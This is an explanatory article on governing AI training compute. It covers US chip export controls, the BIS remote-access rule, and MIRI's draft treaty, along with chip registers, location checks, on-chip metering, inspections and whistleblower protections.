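A law based on training compute works only if a developer reports its run or the authorities find it. Rules on chips take effect earlier. A government that controls who can buy or rent advanced chips limits the total compute that a country or company can gather, wherever the chips are. Low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs, so governments keep most of this power.

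### What American export controls limit

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls define restricted chips by their performance and cover chipmaking equipment such as ASML's lithography machines (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The US government still allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips.

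A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, issued a rule on this that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is

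**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s**

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in a little over four months. The rule therefore mainly restricts larger runs.

The threshold also applies to the total across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This definition would probably cover sites that train one model together. The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. Qualifying American companies are exempt. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled the export of some model weights.

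Congress may go further. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed stricter chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had already reported the plan to add the measures to the defence bill and the Chinese government's objection.

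### Why total compute still matters

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because developers who train over slow links need as much compute as anyone else. The replica penalty strengthens their case, since a shortage of chips would limit a developer more if it spread its chips across sites. Large companies can also adopt any method that works well for small networks, and they have far more chips to use it on.

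In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, make a similar argument about tracking. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even with all their sites combined, so a government can follow their chip purchases however many buildings they use. Heim and Pilz warn that reinforcement learning could make tracking harder because it needs less communication between sites.

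Algorithmic progress threatens export controls more than training across distant sites does. Restricting chips limits how many operations a developer can run, but DeepSeek has repeatedly got more out of each operation. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but how far behind they are also depends on algorithms.

Limits on networking equipment have lost more of their effect. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on large clusters only if they had both high computing speed and network connections above 100 gigabits per second. Google has since trained a model over far slower connections, so a fast network is no longer a reliable sign of joint training. Connections inside a server still matter because chips that share a copy of the model must communicate constantly. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls focus more on those connections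 and on the speed of a chip's memory. Fast memory also accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

Export controls do not restrict what the United States and its companies train. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, propose limits that would bind everyone. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to prevent it until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar moratorium.

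The United States and China would lead the agreement. It sorts new training runs by total compute:

| Training compute | Rule | Past runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Orion-100B's two-day test |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 4 |

Nobody can recall open models that people have already downloaded, so the draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. A new international body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

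A run in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Covenant-72B's scattered, anonymous participants could hardly have met these conditions. In practice, the treaty would probably end permissionless training above 10^22 FLOP.

The proposed treaty would also require any cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together over a network, so the definition includes distributed training.

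### Why the cluster limit is so low

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to match the limits on training. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore run small experiments but would be too slow for a banned training run. Few individuals own that many chips, so the chip limit would affect few hobbyists. The draft lets the international body lower the limit if necessary, but a lower limit would be harder to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find.

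The training limits are low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because Scher and colleagues wanted to leave room for algorithms to improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22, and anyone could train it without approval. The treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods.

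In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for MIRI, Rahman (2026) concludes that although spreading hardware over many sites makes large runs more expensive, rules must still be designed to detect distributed training, so registering clusters by size alone would not be enough. Rahman recommends combining limits on clusters with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

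### Registers that follow each chip

A register lets governments add up a developer's chips across all its sites. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a list with locations, quantities, connections and serial numbers where available. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Authorities could use forensic accounting to compare the register with sales records and the accounts of chip distributors.

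New chips would be relatively easy to track because so few factories make advanced processors and their high-bandwidth memory that inspectors could follow each chip from production to installation. For billing, cloud companies already record chip-hours and which hardware customers use. Ansari rates the use of such records as currently deployable, though they don't cover chips that companies run for themselves.

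Finding chips sold before the treaty would be much harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but governments would need mandatory reporting and police powers to find smaller ones. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Governments would also have to verify one another's lists, since China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

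A full register of chips would reveal how much computing power companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies have. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but other countries might see that as unfair. The draft doesn't require governments to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely. The harm to trade would fall mainly on countries outside the treaty, because members would normally refuse to supply them with AI chips or the machines that make them.

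### Limiting memory as well as speed

The draft's memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included it specifically to prevent illicit distributed training. Every site in a DiLoCo run must hold a full copy of the model, so capping each site's memory also caps the size of the model, however many sites take part. The limit would be less effective against methods that split a model between participants, so it needs to be combined with a register.

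Regulators could adopt this limit immediately, because manufacturers publish how much memory each chip has. The main drawback is that people also need memory to run models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, would exceed the limit even when compressed, so anyone who wanted to run it would have to use a monitored facility. A hospital or newspaper that chose an open model for privacy would lose some of that privacy, depending on what the inspectors could see.

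### Location checks built into chips

A chip can help to prove where it is by replying to a message from a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed**

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the server can verify which chip answered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies protecting that key as the main security problem.

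A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because congestion or a deliberate delay could also slow the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports precision of 79 kilometres where many servers were nearby and 298 kilometres where the closest was farther away. That is enough to distinguish Texas from Shenzhen, but not Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia.

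This is one of the more mature hardware measures. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Manufacturers could add the feature to existing chips through a software update. More secure hardware attached to the chip would take perhaps one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

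The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that may join the defence package, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The existing prototype makes Foster's account plausible. The bill would also allow physical inspections or company statements, though a company's statement is much weaker evidence than a signed reply.

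*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that limits what a location check reveals by measuring its own position and reporting only that it is in an allowed area. Foreign buyers might still object to owning chips that respond to American servers, and some might choose another supplier. Countries could reduce this problem by running the servers jointly. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that current checks also leave enforcement to people, and proposes hardware that would act against a chip in the wrong place. Such hardware would deter smuggling more strongly, but it would give whoever controls it power over another country's computers.

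### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering would count a chip's operations, which a location check can't do. It might use a licence that runs down as the chip works and has to be renewed. Regulators could add up the counts from many sites, so distributing a run would not hide its size. They would still need to know which counts belonged to the same run and what share came from training.

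H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging rather than to resist a dishonest owner. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors per block. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so the chip has room for them. Ansari says metering still needs research because nobody has a working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues think that once such mechanisms are developed, engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years if governments already know where the chips are.

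Metering could protect privacy better than having inspectors read a company's code, since a regulator might need only the totals. But the draft treaty would also let the United States and China disable chips remotely if they could not verify compliance. Few governments would readily accept that for the computers their hospitals, banks and armed forces rely on.

### Inspections

Until such chips exist, Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site continuously. The inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. A facility would have to switch off its chips if the inspectors couldn't tell whether it was following the rules.

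Similar arrangements already exist for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Methods for inspecting computation are less mature. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperated. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion, and that accuracy falls when a training run is spread across several providers.

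Scher and colleagues also suggest slowing the connections between chips so that the chips can run models but not train them. Low-communication training weakens this proposal because their reasoning is based on the training methods of 2025. Inspectors would have to limit the connections within each replica as well as those between sites.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. The United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant to reassure each about the other. Both countries' intelligence services would continue to monitor the other side, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would fall far short of proving a violation.

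Inspections would also expose trade secrets. Developers in the middle band would have to show inspectors all their training code and data. The draft lets inspectors review data on site and forbids them to take it away, but they could still remember a useful method.

### Protecting people who report violations

A secret training run needs engineers, suppliers and people to maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. The treaty would ban retaliation against them and their families, cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and provide anonymous reporting channels. Members would also offer asylum. These protections would cover contractors, suppliers and anyone else with important information, unlike California's rules, which protect employees responsible for managing certain risks.

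This requires no new technology and works however widely the chips are spread. Governments could pass the domestic protections now. International asylum would need more negotiation, though it has precedents. In 1992, the United States made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had expertise in weapons or other high-technology fields.

Mistaken or malicious whistleblower reports could expose companies' trade secrets, and governments might see asylum for whistleblowers as a reward for betraying their country. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but warned that this could look like paying citizens to defect. They also want governments to interview researchers in fields close to the banned work, which is far more intrusive than waiting for someone to come forward.

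### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign the treaty. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and expect more support once leaders understand the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should justify a halt. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Relations in late 2026 are a poor starting point, with the United States tightening chip controls and China denouncing them. But both countries could benefit from limits that they don't trust each other to keep voluntarily.

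Others would prefer to wait until models are clearly dangerous, or to pause briefly and have AI solve the remaining safety problems. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that the AI doing the safety work might be untrustworthy. More chips would also enter circulation in the meantime. These are good reasons to prepare the registers and inspections early, even for someone who doubts that the training ban should begin now.

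The ban on research is harder to defend. It would restrict publication and require governments to monitor scientists, and it could cover useful work in statistics or computing. Scher and colleagues regret the restriction but see no alternative, because better algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible on consumer computers, and monitoring those would be far more invasive. Their argument is consistent, but it means the treaty cannot work through chip controls alone.

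Critics also fear that centralising chips and monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power, and that narrow legal authority and joint control would limit abuse. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, people would live under the monitoring for decades to guard against a more distant danger.

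The treaty leaves the chips in place, which some people who share MIRI's fears might find too lenient. A country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade. Scher and colleagues accepted this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, relying on other countries to detect the run and intervene. Their draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, pre-emptive action in self-defence, so a mistaken accusation could start a conflict. To reduce that danger, the draft would require an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but a frightened government could still act sooner.

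The proposed treaty's permission to keep running existing models may be its most outdated provision. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that AI might soon speed up its progress dramatically. If models can contribute that much to research, inspectors would have to check how companies use models as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expected checks on use to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.
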